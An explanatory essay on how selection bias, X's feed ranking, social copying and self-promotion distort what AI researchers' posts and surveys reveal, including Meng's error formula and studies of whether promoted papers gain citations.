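The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a way to calculate how far a selected group's average will be from the true one. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), he shows that

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average opinion of the people observed minus the average for the whole population. The share of the population observed is f, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, a measure of how much people differ. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation across the whole population between being observed and holding the opinion. If people who fear AI are more likely to post, ρ is positive for fear of AI.

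We can derive Meng's formula by assigning a 1 to everyone we observe and a 0 to everyone else. The error equals the covariance between these numbers and people's opinions, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. Since this is algebra, it holds for any sample, as long as the people observed say what they really think.

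Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 AI researchers post, half of all researchers hold some opinion, and the correlation between posting and holding it is 0.05. These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured this correlation for AI researchers. The error from counting only posters, in standard deviations, is the correlation times √((1 − f)/f), where f is the fraction of researchers who post. Here f is 0.02, so the square root is 7 and the error is 0.35 standard deviations. The standard deviation (σ) is 0.5 when half of researchers hold the opinion, so the error is 17.5 percentage points, and 67.5% of posters will hold it.

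In this example, a correlation of only 0.05 means that people who hold the opinion are about twice as likely to post as those who don't (2.7% compared with 1.3%). Five filters that each favoured people who hold the opinion by a factor of 1.16 would be enough to produce this difference.

We can also express the error as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate answer if they all replied. A random sample of n people typically errs by about 1/√n standard deviations, so with an error of 0.35 standard deviations, the 2,000 posters tell us only as much about the field's average opinion as about eight random respondents would. Doubling the number of posters without changing the correlation would raise the effective sample size only to about 17.

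The same calculation works for a survey like the latest one from AI Impacts, which had 1,580 usable responses from about 19,900 invitations.

| | Share observed | Correlation | Error in standard deviations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 posters among 100,000 researchers | 2% | 0.05 | 0.35 | 8 |
| 1,580 respondents among 19,900 invited | 7.9% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 35 |
| The same survey with a weaker correlation | 7.9% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 860 |

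If the correlation is the same for both groups, the survey's error is about half the posters', but only because its respondents are compared with a smaller population. As a sample of all 100,000 researchers, the 1,580 respondents would have an error of 0.39, slightly larger than the posters'. The survey's advantage depends mostly on weakening the correlation, which hiding the topic from invitees, paying them and sending reminders all help to do.

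Random selection weakens the correlation far more. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a probability sample keeps it to around one divided by the square root of the population size, which is about 0.003 for 100,000 researchers. A self-selected group has no such guarantee, and even a randomly chosen group loses it if many people refuse to answer.

We can measure these errors in election surveys because the vote count later gives the true answer. Meng estimated that the correlation between answering a large 2016 survey and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Even a correlation that small would make an estimate from 2.3 million voters' responses no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

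Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with a poll of 60,000 Americans. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were about as informative as a random sample of 19, and no state's sample was equivalent to a random sample of more than 22. That corresponds to errors of at least 0.2 standard deviations, not far below the 0.35 in the invented example. Chooi's calculation included respondents who may not have voted, which could exaggerate the problem, but Trump's supporters were still under-represented among confirmed voters. Since a professional poll can be this far off, an error of 0.35 is plausible for people who post whenever they like.

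### Why weighting doesn't solve the problem

Pollsters try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it, counting some people more and others less until the sample matches the population on known traits. Suppose half of a field works in the United States and half in Europe, but 80% of the people who post are American. If 61% of Americans and 31% of Europeans agree with a statement, as in the NLP survey, 55% of posters will agree. Giving each region half the weight lowers the estimate to 46%, which is the share of the whole field that agrees.

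The correction worked because we assumed that Americans who post think like Americans who don't. Suppose instead that 75% of the Americans who post agree. The weighted figure is then 53%, which is still seven points too high. Knowing the posters' country, age and job would not reveal the mistake.

According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), adjustment can remove selection bias if the chance of observing someone depends only on things we know about them, but this is very rare in practice. If the chance also depends on the opinion we are trying to measure, removing the bias would require knowing the opinions of the people who stayed silent.

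In the poll that Chooi studied, for example, the pollsters had matched respondents to American adults on traits such as gender and race, but the sample still contained too few Trump voters. The bias mostly disappeared when they applied weights that included the election result, but by then the poll was no longer needed. Chooi also tried correcting the 2024 figures with the correlations from 2016, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 percentage points to five. This worked because the bias had stayed similar and an election had revealed it.

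There is no full count of AI researchers' views on whether scaling will succeed. The closest substitute would be a survey that asked people both what they think and how often they post, as the NLP survey did. Comparing frequent posters' views with everyone else's would give a rough estimate of the correlation between opinion and posting, though the estimate would be more convincing if fewer respondents had found the survey on Twitter.

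### Safety leaders and laboratory staff

Groups selected in other ways are also biased. A February 2026 survey covered leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety connected with the Summit on Existential Security, and its published results cover only the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Each gave a date by which they thought artificial general intelligence had an even chance of arriving, and the middle half of these dates ran from about 2032 to 2037. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120.

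Much of the contrast probably comes from who took part, though the questions also differed and the surveys were more than two years apart. People who attend the same meetings and read the same forecasts tend to reach similar conclusions, so the narrow range shouldn't make us more confident in the dates.

According to SMARTmania, Palisade openly says that it approached interviewees through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon's warning. It has so far published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded.

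The interviews therefore can't show how many laboratory employees are worried. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, but we can't tell from the series whether one in three of his colleagues agrees with him or one in a hundred. Nanda's 10% is easier to compare with wider expert opinion because it matches the median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, although that survey's question also covered permanent disempowerment. The interviews do let us hear well-placed people explain their reasons, which a questionnaire rarely allows.

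### Informed people or representative ones

People who rely on expert attention can answer that monitoring requires informed people, whether or not they are typical. Meng himself stresses that data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

This reply works when the panel includes enough people in each area. Suppose a panel has ten robotics specialists, and each has a 30% chance of sharing an important robotics result. The chance that at least one of them shares it is 97%, whatever they think about AI in general. With only two specialists, it is 51%. If the tracker lists only stories that at least three people have shared, the ten specialists will get the result listed 62% of the time, while two specialists can't get it listed unless someone outside their field shares it too.

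The reply is weaker when a tracker ranks stories from different areas against each other. If the panel also has 300 specialists in language models who share at the same rate, an important result in their field will collect about 90 shares, while an equally important one in robotics collects three. The tracker's builder could partly correct for this by dividing the shares by the number of specialists in each area. But that would not help with areas that have no specialists on the panel, or with results the specialists know about but can't discuss.

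A biased panel may also be good enough for tracking changes. When critics showed that a very large COVID-19 survey had overestimated vaccination in the United States, *Big data, big problems* (2021) replied that the survey was meant to detect trends quickly, such as a sudden rise in symptoms. It argued that the data defect correlation doesn't help judge whether a survey suits that purpose. The same could be true of expert attention. If posters overstate the field's enthusiasm for scaling by the same 20 points every year, a ten-point fall among posters still reflects a ten-point fall in the field.

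But this requires the bias to stay the same, which is hard to assume when people are moving to Bluesky, changing employers or learning that a public ranking now includes them. If researchers on X suddenly seem to favor regulation more, an observer should check whether the same people are posting as before.

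## How ranking, copying and promotion distort what is seen

X's software determines which users see a researcher's post. Those users often share things because others already have, and some also have a product to sell. A tracker that collects every post by its panel bypasses X's ranking of those posts, but the panel's members still choose what to share from feeds that X has ranked.

### How X scores a post

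X's default feed, called For You, mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. In August 2026, X published much more of the code behind this feed, including the numbers that determine the order of posts. As Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, explains, a model called Phoenix predicts how likely a particular user is to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

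score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to send it elsewhere | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending in a direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Clicking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These weights multiply predictions about what one user will do, not counts of what others have done, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. According to X, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to make any difference.

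When an AI researcher posts a link to a paper, the most useful response is usually to open the link and read the paper, but the ranking formula gives almost no weight to opening outside links.

X keeps changing the weights its ranking algorithm gives to users' reactions. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracks the releases with the help of an AI model. He reports that one from late 2026 gave a like 0.708 points and "not interested" −55.72. That penalty had grown four times since August, but measured in likes it had fallen from 86 to 79 because a like was now worth more.

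The formula can rank a post that draws replies above one that draws more likes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post about a careful new paper, a 0.2% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.02% chance of clicking "not interested". With the newer weights, and assuming that a reply still counts for 5 and a copied link for 20, the post scores about 0.054. Another post announces that AI research has hit a wall and asks who agrees. The user is less likely to like this post (3%) or copy its link (0.05%), and more likely to click "not interested" (0.1%). But the user has a 3% chance of replying, which raises the score to about 0.126, more than twice that of the first post.

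The same release may remove this reward. X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and says its ranking ignores predicted replies to them. Without those predicted replies, the second post would score about −0.024 and rank below every post with a positive score. Mick could not confirm that the change was live, because the last switch is not in the public code.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes several adjustments made to a post's score after the sum. The software multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. If a researcher reposts a colleague's paper without comment, her followers are less likely to see it than an equally engaging post of her own. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, so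 if she shares ten papers in a morning, the posts reduce one another's chances of being seen.

Another adjustment favours conversation between people who follow each other by raising the weight on a predicted reply to their original posts from 5 to 20. Researchers who follow each other will therefore tend to see more of one another's posts, at least those likely to start a discussion, which makes them more likely to share the same things.

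X also tests some new posts from smaller accounts by showing them to people who don't follow those accounts. According to Mick, it now limits these tests to people who read the language of the post. This makes an English-speaking observer even less likely to come across a Chinese researcher who writes in Chinese.

The published code shows how X combines its predictions but not which posts the trained model favours. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* notes that earlier versions visibly favoured Elon Musk's posts, whereas any such bias would now be inside the model. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X also kept some systems private, including those that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

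X's ranking may change again. In October 2026, Musk announced models meant to predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read to the end. X had not disclosed how much these models would influence ranking, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. If an AI story gets twice as many views in November as a similar one got in August, the difference may come from the ranking rather than from greater interest.

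### What ranked feeds show people

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how ranking affects real users. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to either the ranked feed or a chronological one, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed.

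The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed, while posts from political activists were 27% more common and entertainment posts 21% more common. Conservative posts appeared 20% more often and liberal ones 3% more often.

People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by about 0.12 standard deviations, although their party loyalties didn't change measurably. They also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts they found through the ranked feed. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also differ from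 other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

The change in whom people followed is the most important result for anyone building a tracker. Among people who started on the chronological feed, some were assigned to the ranked feed. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who stayed on the chronological setting, so ranking had changed what they would see even with it turned off. A tracker that uses PageRank counts follows as votes of confidence, but some of those follows exist only because X once recommended the account.

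In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report a preregistered audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm. The algorithm amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan material, but it may also have shown people more of what they already believed.

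Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, which found that the For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers explain this by saying that people engage more with content they disagree with. Experts do this too. If a researcher replies to a bad argument to refute it, X's model may learn to show her more of the same, and a tracker that counts replies will record her refutation as interest.

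These studies mainly concern politics and personal values, so their findings may not all apply to AI posts. It is fairly safe to infer that the feed also favours AI posts that provoke a response, since the published formula doesn't use different weights for AI. But we can't assume that it favours any particular side in arguments about AI. The effect probably also varies by subject, since posts about extinction or a new AI law resemble the political content in these studies, unlike posts about faster ways to train models.

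### How copying makes agreement look stronger

Researchers can also see how many people have liked or shared a post, which may influence whether they share it themselves. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the effect of such counts on music choices in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between them had to come from the visitors' behaviour.

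When visitors could see the counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less so, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among people who saw no counts came first in one world and 40th in another. Seeing the counts had a stronger effect when the site listed songs in order of popularity, as a ranked feed roughly does. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

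We can't know which AI papers would have been popular if different people had posted first. Experts may copy each other less than people choosing free music do, because they can judge a paper for themselves and have a reputation to protect. But reading a paper takes much longer than listening to a song, so it is tempting to trust a colleague who seems to have read it.

Copying can also make a group overconfident. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about subjects such as geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times, and some could see the others' estimates between attempts. Seeing these estimates made the students' answers more similar and the students more confident, but did not make the group as a whole more accurate. The growing agreement was therefore not a sign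 that the students were getting closer to the truth.

We can estimate how much correlation reduces the value of a large number of voices. Suppose n experts give equally variable judgements, and each pair of experts has a correlation of r. If they were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one expert's judgement. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of independent experts who would give an equally precise average is therefore

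effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

In AI Weekly's recap, 33 tracked experts shared the most-shared link. If their choices correlate at 0.3, the effective number of independent sharers is 33/(1 + 32 × 0.3), or about 3. The 0.3 is invented, but the table shows that even a much weaker correlation greatly reduces the effective number.

| Correlation between experts | 33 experts count as | 330 experts count as |
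|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 330 |
| 0.05 | 12.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between experts is r, the effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.3, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 3.3 independent experts, so a tracker would gain far more from finding people who don't read one another than from adding hundreds who do.

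The formula gives only a rough discount for a count of shares. It describes the average judgement of a whole group, whereas a tracker usually reports only the people who shared an item. Experts also agree when each recognises a breakthrough independently, which is the agreement an observer hopes to find. So r should include only agreement with other causes, such as copying, having the same employer or seeing the same ranked feed. These causes are hard to separate from sound judgement, because real breakthroughs get copied too.

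### Posts with something to gain

People who work at AI companies have good reasons to promote their employer's models. They are often proud of the work, they want to support their colleagues, and many own stock in the company. Suppose a panel of 1,000 people includes 60 employees of one laboratory and five of another, and that half of a laboratory's employees share its launches, compared with 2% of everyone else. A launch by the first laboratory will get about 49 shares, and an equally important launch by the second will get about 22. Although nobody has said anything untrue, the panel's builder has created this gap by including more employees of the first laboratory.

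Companies can attract attention to a model before most outsiders can test it. In August 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman posted a photograph of strawberries, which many people took as a hint about a project code-named Strawberry. A tracker that counted the reactions would have flagged a model that hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have tested. But the hint was accurate, and OpenAI released the model, o1, about five weeks later. Teasers can therefore give observers early notice, but companies choose what to reveal and don't usually advertise their disappointments.

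The rewards for posting don't always go to the most useful posts. When the AI researcher Jason Wei started using Twitter seriously in 2022, he recorded how many likes and new followers each of his main posts received. Wei, in *Observations from tracking Twitter*, describes 83 posts over about 15 months, during which he went from 378 followers to 23,600. These are some of the posts he singled out:

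| Post | New followers within a day | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Joining OpenAI | 3,500 | 3,300 |
| Becoming a research scientist at Google | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| Chinese proverbs in AI | 289 | 2,200 |
| Meme about prompting | 85 | 1,200 |

The announcement that he was joining OpenAI brought in about 15% of the followers he gained in the period. It may have been sensible to follow him for that reason, since someone inside OpenAI is likely to hear important news early, but the job didn't make him a better judge of that news.

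Wei also tried to predict how well each post would do, but his forecasts correlated only slightly with the results. Having four times as many followers didn't bring him four times as many likes. But as he became better known, the share of new followers who arrived when he hadn't recently posted rose from 41% early on to 61% near the end. Part of his later growth may therefore reflect his earlier success more than his new posts.

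Wei stopped keeping the log after he noticed that he was spending his free moments thinking up jokes and clever posts that would get likes. This is only one case, but it shows that a researcher with no product to promote can still start writing for likes.

Paid promotion is harder to detect. A company can pay the owner of a popular account to praise its model, and American consumer-protection rules generally require the owner to disclose the payment. Without that disclosure, the post looks like a sincere recommendation. Share counts don't show which posts were paid for, so a tracker can't use them alone to estimate how common such posts are.

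Automated accounts can also distort any system that lets the public vote. Spammers trying to influence search results began targeting Digg's open beta within hours of its launch in January 2026, and the company closed it two months later, according to Engadget. Digg now follows a chosen list of people, which makes direct vote-stuffing much harder. But bots could still influence the people on the list, since a post with 5,000 fake likes may look worth reading.

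### Correcting for amplification

The simplest remedy is to count original shares instead of views or likes. An original share is a post in which a panel member writes about an item in their own words. Counting these removes most of the influence of bots and the general public. It also excludes plain reposts, which take the least thought. But some excellent researchers only repost, so a tracker could lose a good deal of useful information. An original post may also just reword someone else's recommendation.

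Giving extra weight to the first people who share an item would further reduce the effect of copying, because they have fewer earlier shares to copy. But the ranking would then favour people who are online all day and employees who knew about a launch in advance.

A tracker can avoid X's ranking by collecting its panel's posts in chronological order. This makes the collection complete and easier to repeat, but the builders have to pay for the data, and the method doesn't help them find good posts by people outside the panel. Ranking also still affects the panel itself, because its members have already used ranked feeds to decide what to read and, as Gauthier and colleagues found, whom to follow.

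Discounting employees when they share their own company's products addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. In the example of the two laboratories, removing their own employees would leave 19 shares for one launch and 20 for the other. But employees know the product best and are often the first to give details. An employee who publicly criticises her company's new model is especially worth hearing, so the discount should apply only to promotion. The builder has to keep track of who works where to apply it, and will still miss investors, consultants and people who receive undisclosed payments.

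A tracker could also count each organisation only once. If the 33 people who share a link work at six organisations, the tracker counts six. This prevents a large laboratory from filling the ranking with its own news and limits the effect of colleagues copying one another. But it gives a start-up with five researchers the same weight as Google, and treats two Google researchers in unrelated fields as if they had one opinion.

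A less drastic version applies the formula for correlated voices within each organisation. If 12 colleagues share a link and their choices correlate at 0.5, they count as 12/(1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 1.8 people. Someone still has to choose the correlation. They could estimate it from how often colleagues have shared the same items, but the estimate would include occasions when colleagues independently recognised good work.

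Every correction discards some useful information, so a tracker could publish its raw counts beside the adjusted ones. If a story ranks highly on both, one company's staff probably didn't push it up the rankings, although researchers at several companies may still have copied it from the same famous account.

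## Whether widely shared papers prove influential

Research papers allow the best numerical test of expert attention, because anyone can look up years later how often other researchers cited them. The first question is whether shared papers go on to collect more citations, and the second is whether they would have collected fewer if nobody had shared them. If sharing itself produces the citations, they are not evidence that the people who shared a paper had recognised its value.

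The claim that tweets predict citations goes back to Gunther Eysenbach's *Can Tweets Predict Citations?* (2011), which offered early evidence from medical papers. Most research since then has been about whether tweets also cause citations.

### An estimate from half a million papers

Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) estimated how many citations authors gain by promoting their work, using more than half a million papers in computer science and physics. Most of the papers are in physics; an earlier preprint of the study (Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz, 2024) lists 501,766 physics papers and 18,113 in computer science. To save computing power, the researchers estimated effects from only a tenth of the physics papers. They counted citations over the five years after a paper first appeared, so the newest papers date from 2017.

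Bagchi and colleagues looked separately at promotion on X and the use of arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review.

| Action | Extra citations in computer science | Extra citations in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Posting on arXiv before formal publication | 21.1 ± 17.4 | 3.9 ± 1.1 |
| Revising the arXiv version | 18.4 ± 17.6 | 4.3 ± 0.9 |
| Promotion on X | 44.4 ± 8.0 | 6.9 ± 3.5 |

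The average computer science paper in the data had about 70 citations, so 44 more would be a very large gain. The benefit of posting early is much less certain and could be as small as four citations.

Well-known authors attract both tweets and citations, so a simple comparison of tweeted and untweeted papers would be misleading. Bagchi and colleagues therefore built two models. One predicts a paper's citations from traits such as its authors' records, its venue, its subfield and its date. The other uses the same traits to predict the chance that someone tweeted about the paper. This chance determines how heavily each paper counts. An untweeted paper that had an 80% chance of being tweeted counts as 1/(1 − 0.8), or five papers, because it stands in for the many similar papers that people tweeted about.

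This method is called doubly robust estimation because it gives the right answer on average if either model is correct. But it can't correct for a factor that affects both tweets and citations if neither model includes it, such as a paper's quality relative to others at the same conference.

The model that predicts tweets is also suspiciously accurate. Given one tweeted and one untweeted computer science paper, it identifies the tweeted one 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the equivalent model of early arXiv posting. This is probably because the traits include the total number of followers of everyone who tweeted about the paper. That total should be zero for an untweeted paper, so it almost gives the model the answer. As a result, hardly any untweeted papers resemble the tweeted ones, and the estimate has to rely on extrapolation.

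When Bagchi and colleagues used only the citation model, the estimated gain from tweeting fell from 44.4 to 11.9 ± 1.9, and the gain from early posting fell from 21.1 to 9.0 ± 3.7. Both methods suggest that promotion helps, but their estimates of the gain from tweeting differ by a factor of nearly four.

The estimated gain from tweeting in computer science grew from 1.5 citations in the first year to 14 in the fifth, while in physics it stayed between one and two a year. Bagchi and colleagues see the growth in computer science as a sign of word of mouth, in which each citation leads new readers to the paper. They may be right, but a better paper's citation lead would also grow each year without any promotion.

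Even a precise estimate would reveal little about expert attention, because the study counted a paper as promoted if any account, even a bot, had tweeted about it. By that standard, 13,564 of the computer science papers counted as promoted and 2,929 did not.

### How selection and promotion can look the same

An invented example shows why the cause of a citation gap is hard to identify. Suppose there are 200 papers, 100 strong and 100 ordinary, and a curator on X shares 100 of them. Five years later, the shared papers average 40 citations and the others average 20. The table shows two possible explanations.

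| | Selection alone | Promotion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong papers among the 100 shared | 75 | 50 |
| Strong papers among the 100 not shared | 25 | 50 |
| Citations of a strong paper | 50 | 30, or 60 if shared |
| Citations of an ordinary paper | 10 | 10, or 20 if shared |
| Average for shared papers | 40 | 40 |
| Average for other papers | 20 | 20 |

If the papers a curator shares receive twice as many citations as other papers, there could be two explanations. Either she is good at recognising strong papers and her posts have no effect on citations, or she picks papers at random and her posts double their citations. Her followers would see the same gap in both cases, but only the first explanation would give them reason to trust her judgement.

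The usual measures of accuracy can even make the curator who picks at random look better than the good judge. Suppose we call a paper influential if it gets more than 30 citations. The good judge has a precision of 75%, which is 1.5 times the base rate of 50%. The random picker's precision is only 50%, but that is twice the base rate, which is 25% because no paper passes 30 citations unless she shares it. Her recall is also higher, at 100% compared with the good judge's 75%.

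### Two curators and their matched papers

In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of selecting papers from the effect of promoting them for AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, two popular accounts that share new AI papers. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers, or about five a day, and Komatsuzaki shared 1,273. About half of these posts appeared within a day of the paper's release on arXiv.

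Weissburg and colleagues used matching, which means finding an unshared paper that closely resembles each shared one and then comparing the two groups. They matched papers on nine traits:

- the year, the venue and whether the paper was free to read
- the number of authors
- the first author's h-index and total citations
- the highest h-index and the highest citation total among all the authors
- the topic, judged by an embedding of the title and abstract

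The comparison covered 6,890 papers shared by AK and 955 shared by Komatsuzaki, after excluding those with incomplete data or no good match. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, 1.7 times the median of 14 for their matches. The papers Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, 2.6 times the median of 12 for their matches. The two results aren't independent, because AK had also shared 65% of Komatsuzaki's papers.

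Matching removes only differences in the listed traits, and only as precisely as the researchers record them. Weissburg and colleagues appear to have sorted authors into three bands, so they could have paired a star with a successful but less prominent author. A curator may also notice a paper's striking result or working code, neither of which is among the nine traits.

Matching papers on a fairly good measure of quality would still leave much of the gap. In the example where selection alone produces the gap, suppose we match papers on a rating that correctly identifies strong and ordinary papers 80% of the time. The shared papers still average 40 citations, and their matches average about 26. The ratio is 1.5, not far below AK's 1.7, even though sharing has no effect in this example.

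Weissburg and colleagues checked for hidden differences in quality by comparing the conference review scores of shared papers and their matches. Scores were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs, but they showed no significant difference. If the curators had been selecting strongly for what reviewers reward, a difference should have shown up in that many pairs. But a paper can get ordinary reviews and still be widely used and cited, and an experienced curator may be good at spotting such papers.

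Weissburg and colleagues also used the review scores to correct their estimate. They assumed that sharing a paper doesn't change its score, so any gap in scores must come from something else, and they subtracted that gap from the gap in citations. Before the correction, sharing appeared to raise a paper's chance of being in the more-cited half by 19 percentage points and in the top tenth by 9 points. The correction made the effects smaller, but all remained above zero. The correction works only if hidden differences between papers affect scores and citations equally, which is hard to check. Some reviewers may also have seen the curators' posts, which could have influenced their scores.

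The curators shared some authors' work repeatedly. Sergey Levine was an author on 85 of the papers AK shared, Furu Wei on 82 and Jianfeng Gao on 71. Luke Zettlemoyer ranked first among the authors Komatsuzaki shared, with 31 papers, and fourth among those AK shared, with 64. These researchers may simply publish a lot, so the counts don't prove the curators favoured them.

The shared papers came from institutions around the world, with the largest clusters in the United States and Europe. From 2018 to 2021 both curators kept sharing mainly American work, even though the American share of AI papers in online archives fell slightly and China's rose. Many affiliations were missing, and Weissburg and colleagues say they aren't accusing either curator of deliberate bias. Among first authors for whom software could guess a gender, about 80% were men, close to the 77% among people receiving computing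 doctorates in the United States. If sharing raises citations, a curator's preference for American papers would later make them look more influential than equally good Chinese ones.

### Trials that choose papers at random

A randomised trial avoids selection bias because chance decides which papers get promoted. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) report running such a trial in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. The 11 scientists, who began with about 4,000 to 39,000 followers each, each chose one journal in ecology, marine science or a related field. Their coordinator picked five new papers from a journal at random, and the scientist tweeted about one but not the other four. They did this ten times for each journal, giving 110 promoted papers and 440 controls.

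In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the promoted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet. But three years later the promoted papers averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar, compared with 12.0 for the controls, a gain of 12%. In Web of Science, a more selective database, the gain was 7%. Chance could easily explain both differences.

The trial was too small to detect gains of that size. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 330 promoted papers to detect a true gain of 12%, and 770 to detect one of 7%. Their figures imply, very roughly, that the true effect on Google Scholar citations was between a loss of a tenth and a gain of a third. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but a single post almost certainly doesn't double a paper's citations in these fields.

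Two other trials also found no gain in citations. Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025), in *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, followed 177 neurosurgery papers for four and a half years after a journal's account had promoted half of them with one post each. The promoted papers averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a trial of 162 papers, the promoted and unpromoted papers both had a median of one citation after about a year.

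Some trials did report gains, but Branch and colleagues point out problems with several of them:

- In a trial of heart and chest surgery papers, tweets from 13 accounts seemed to bring 3.1 citations in a year, compared with 0.7 for the controls. An outside reanalysis found no benefit, though the original researchers stand by their result.
- A trial of 694 cardiology papers found 12% more citations for promoted papers, but the journals had also made those papers free to read for a day. The result was no longer significant after a correction for how unevenly citations are spread.
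- A campaign for 24 headache papers used press releases, videos, Reddit and Wikipedia as well as tweets. Citations rose by 11% to 19%, depending on the database.

The blog post *Promoted papers keep pulling ahead* (2026) cites a trial by Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach in which promoted papers were still extending their lead over the others after 36 months. The trial promoted papers through recommended links on publishers' websites, so it is only indirect evidence about X.

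### Whether AI is different

None of these trials involved AI papers, and there are good reasons to expect a larger effect in AI. Branch and colleagues note that about half the followers of a scientist with a large account are members of the public, who don't write papers that could cite the work. AK's followers probably include many more people who will write a related paper within the year. AI researchers also face hundreds of new papers a day, so a good paper can easily go unnoticed unless someone points to it.

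The ecologists' experiment added one post per paper, whereas a popular AI paper gets many. Vincent Traag, who studies citation data at Leiden University, told Chemistry World that the experiment was very well executed but that the effect might be larger if several people tweeted about a paper, though he still expected it to be modest.

A natural experiment on arXiv shows that visibility can affect citations even when the readers are specialists. The archive's daily announcements list papers in order of submission, so authors can time their submissions to appear first. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that the median citation count for astrophysics papers listed first was 83% higher than for papers lower down. Some of this was selection, since authors who took the trouble to be first may have had better papers. But papers that were first by accident still had a 44% advantage. In two branches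 of theoretical physics, the accidental advantage was 38% and 71%.

The estimates by Bagchi and colleagues are consistent with this. Relative to the average paper in each field, tweeting appeared to raise citations by 58% in computer science and 29% in physics. Because both figures share the problems described earlier, the comparison between them may be more reliable than either figure alone.

A reasonable guess is that a post by a leading AI curator raises citations by more than the 12% in the ecology trial, but by less than the whole gap that Weissburg and colleagues found. A curator could measure the effect by choosing twice as many papers as she wanted to share, tossing a coin to decide whether to share each one, and comparing their citations a year or two later. No one appears to have done this in AI. The trial would test only the effect of her posts. To test her judgement as well, she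 could compare the papers she chose but didn't share with similar papers she hadn't chosen.

### Predicting citations from early reactions

Someone who only wants to know which papers the field will soon be discussing doesn't need to know why shared papers get cited, but raw tweet counts seem to be poor predictors. *Which papers cited which tweets?* (2020) cites a 2015 analysis by Lutz Bornmann that combined earlier studies and found only a negligible correlation between tweets and citations. The 2020 paper itself concludes that tweets are more noise than signal.

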